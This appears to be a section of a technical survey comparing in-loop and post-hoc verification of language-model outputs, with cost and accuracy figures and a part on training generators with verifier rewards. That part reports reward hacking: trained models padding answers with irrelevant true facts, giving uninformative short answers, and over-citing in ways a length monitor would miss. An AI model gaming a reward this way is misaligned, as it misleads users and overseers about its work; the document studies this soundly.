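The verifier was so much larger than the generator that scoring took over 80% of the weighted vote's computation. Writing and scoring five answers to a MATH problem took slightly more computation than writing 25 and taking a simple vote. The five scored answers were more accurate on MATH (78.0% against 76.5%), but the 25 unscored ones did better on average across the five sets (56.2% against 54.5%). An operator with a mediocre verifier may do better to use the computation to generate more answers.

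### One verifier, used both ways

In *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate*, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of timing because they used one verifier design for both approaches. They trained the verifier to predict whether a partly written solution would end in the right answer. In the in-loop version, it scores the text after each block of 32 tokens. If the score is low, the generator writes four alternatives for that block, and the system keeps the best. In the post-hoc version, the generator writes four complete answers, and the verifier picks one.

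The table gives average accuracy and average cost across five sets of mathematics and coding problems. Cost includes the verifier and is expressed as a multiple of the cost of one ordinary answer.

| Generator | One answer | Checked during writing | Best of four finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA Base, fine-tuned | 35.3% | 43.4% at 2.7× | 44.9% at 3.9× |
| LLaDA Instruct | 39.4% | 44.8% at 2.2× | 49.8% at 4.0× |
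| Dream | 45.0% | 54.8% at 2.2× | 59.0% at 3.9× |

Choosing the best of four answers was more accurate than checking during generation with all three generators, but it cost more. Checking during generation gave between half and five sixths of the improvement for a little over half the cost. For the same cost as checking during generation, one could choose the best of two or three answers, and we can't tell from these figures which would work better.

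A similar pattern appears in longer texts, though not factual ones. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) used a model that ranks texts by how well they suit a particular user, either to steer a single draft or to choose among finished ones. On seven of nine datasets, the steered draft scored higher than one ordinary draft but lower than the best of four.

A system can also check at intervals. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, built an algorithm with an adjustable gap between checks. It is equivalent to beam search when it checks every step and to best-of-*N* when it checks only at the end. With a strong mathematics model, checking every third step gave about 88% accuracy on one set of problems. Checking every step gave 87.5% and used four times as much computation. A weaker general-purpose model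 did best on the same problems with a check at every step.

Better generators thus seem to need fewer checks, because they produce longer stretches without a mistake. Checking during generation can still be more accurate than a single final check. When Chen and Lu's group adjusted the interval between checks to the task and budget, accuracy was up to 3.6 percentage points higher than with best-of-*N*, which checks only finished outputs.

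### What exists for long factual answers

Li and Flanigan's comparison of correction methods is the closest to a matched test on factual prose, though it used only the same generator throughout, not the same budget. EVER, which checks every sentence during writing, had factual precision about five points higher than RAC, which corrects the finished text once. But EVER took almost 40 times as long, so the result can't show which would work better in equal time.

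Ryu and colleagues also tested both approaches on the same generators, without outside evidence. Their in-loop method improved Llama's biographies far more than Self-Refine, the post-hoc method, but Self-Refine did slightly better for Qwen. The budgets differed here too, because Self-Refine writes each answer more than once.

Ko and colleagues found that rewriting single sentences improved answers to ambiguous questions exactly as much as rewriting whole answers. But their generator never continued from a corrected sentence, so the result is more about how much text to rewrite at once than about when to rewrite it.

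### The case for checking finished answers

Post-hoc verification works with any generator that returns text. DTV has to stop the generator at chosen points, erase text and insert messages. The interfaces to closed models don't allow this, so Zhou and colleagues used only open ones. Methods that read hidden states or change token probabilities have the same limitation. Sentence-level checking is less restricted, and Kang's group ran EVER with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model.

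A finished draft also gives the verifier more to work with. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains why a model can find mistakes in its own output. If three drafts give two different dates for Ingrid Solvane's professorship, the verifier can use the disagreement to decide what to look up. The generator had the same search tool but no particular reason to check the date 1958. A verifier can also concentrate on one claim at a time, without planning the rest of the text.

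This advantage is less certain when the verifier relies on memory. *The Future of Facts* (2026) taught models invented facts and found that the models were better at verifying a fact than at producing it only within a certain range of training exposure. With enough exposure, the two abilities converged. Looking up evidence avoids that limit, which is another reason to give a post-hoc verifier a source.

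Separate checking is easier to audit, because the operator can store each draft with its verdicts and evidence. The operator can also test a new verifier by running it on the stored drafts and comparing the results. With an in-loop system, a different verifier would lead to different drafts, so the operator has to generate the answers again to test it.

An operator can reserve post-hoc checks for answers where a mistake could do serious harm or the generator's confidence appears low. A pharmacy might check every answer its assistant gives that mentions a dose and none about opening hours. Zheng and colleagues are selective within an answer, searching for evidence only on claims that their verifier marks as doubtful. In-loop systems can also be selective. Oh's group, for example, rewrote only low-scoring blocks. But these systems have to run some kind of monitor from the first token.

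### Streamed answers and long documents

Post-hoc verification is poorly suited to services that show text as the model writes it, because they must either hide the answer until the check is complete or correct sentences the user has already read.

In-loop verification shortens this wait but doesn't remove it, because any system that erases text has to hide it until it passes the check. The delay is a few tokens for the algebra checker and the search time for each sentence for a sentence-level fact checker. For DTV, it can be a whole function.

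A single final check also works poorly for long documents, particularly if one error means rejecting the whole text. In the earlier example of a 40-claim answer with 95% accuracy per claim, the generator had to write an average of about 311 claims to get one acceptable answer under that rule. If the system instead checks the text in four sections of ten claims and redraws only the sections that fail, the generator writes an average of 4 × 10/0.95¹⁰, or about 67 claims.

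Each of these checks runs after its section is written but while the document is still being generated. The verifier checks complete paragraphs, and the generator starts the next section from text that has passed. This arrangement seems especially suited to research reports.

### Training the generator on the verdicts

Developers can also use verdicts to train the generator, so that fewer drafts fail. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes several answers to a question, the verifier scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The trained generator can then answer without a verifier, although an operator can still add one.

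In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with VERISCORE's verdicts. They first had to cut the time per verdict from about two minutes to less than five seconds, mainly by running the steps in parallel on 32 processors. They then tried several rewards. The last column shows how often a judging model preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

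| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and comparison with the original answer | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The reward that gave the best factual scores also gave the least helpful answers, because the models had learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one early version replied that he was an immigration lawyer and continued with a long list of correct facts about immigration law. Adding the comparison with the original answer mostly solved this, but precision was 1.6 points lower than with the reward for precision alone.

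Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a simpler reward. An answer scores one if the verifier finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and zero otherwise. For the biography of Solvane, the wrong date would bring the score to zero, while the unsupported claim about five languages would not affect it. Training Qwen3-8B with this reward lowered the share of false or unsupported claims in its long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, and its score for general helpfulness from 54.7 to 53.9. A reward based on VERISCORE lowered the share of such claims to 40.6%, but it reduced the helpfulness score to 42.2.

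The model learned to say less, and most of what it left out was wrong. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). On short questions about little-known subjects, it answered "I don't know" 55% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71% of the total to 27%, and right ones from about 20% to 18%. These results depended on a suitable penalty for drifting from the original model. When the penalty was too weak, the model got high rewards by writing very short, uninformative answers.

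All-or-nothing rewards also provide no learning signal when every answer to a question gets the same score. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, this happened in 137 of 150 training steps with a reward based only on the final outcome. In the same experiments, models trained against a verifier that could not detect padding soon began to cite more material than they needed. Their answers did not become unusually long, so an operator who monitored only length would have missed the exploitation.

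In October 2026, an independent comparison, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt five training methods on Llama 3.1 8B and found that none was significantly better overall than the untrained model. One method reduced long answers to a single word. With the method by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 36% of biographies contained irrelevant claims, but the rerun of that method used only a tenth of the original training steps, so it doesn't refute the published gains. The comparison did not include the all-or-nothing reward. Removing irrelevant claims before scoring lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers, so some of the precision reported in this field probably comes from padding.

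Training doesn't make checking unnecessary. If claims were independent, raising precision from 45.0% to 68.1% would still leave a 20-claim draft with only a one in 2,200 chance of containing no unsupported claims, up from one in 8.6 million. Training may also make the same verifier less useful afterwards. It rewards a false claim that the verifier accepts as much as it rewards a true one, so the errors that remain are more likely to be ones the verifier can't detect. An operator who trains on one verifier's verdicts therefore has good reason to filter with another. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, and used different models for the training verdicts and the final evaluation.

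### Models that check while they reason

Reasoning models write working notes before they answer, and they can use those notes to check a claim or search for evidence. This makes post-hoc verification harder to distinguish from verification during generation, because the check comes after the model has drafted a claim but before it writes the answer. The result can therefore still shape the answer, and the user never sees a correction.

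Reasoning alone doesn't make answers more factual. Chen and Kulikov's group found that DeepSeek-R1's long answers had a factual precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, a similar model without this kind of reasoning. They suggest that R1's training concentrated on mathematics and code. As of their study, training models to search while reasoning had mostly used questions with short answers, which are easy to grade. Long answers are harder to grade because the reward depends on a verifier like VERISCORE, which makes errors.

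Some systems make the check an explicit part of the notes. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), the model lists candidate claims with its confidence in each. The system drops those below a threshold and turns the rest into the answer. This needs no search, but it doesn't remove false claims that the model rates above the threshold.

The final text must then keep to the claims that passed, which models often fail to do. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of claims and asked for a text that contained all of them and nothing else. Even the best models added or omitted something in more than 70% of their texts. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model for this task and used it in a system that drafts an answer, checks its claims and writes a new version. On questions about birthplaces, factual precision rose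 from 65.9% to 86.0%. The trained model still made some mistakes, so the answer may need its own check even if every claim in the notes is true.
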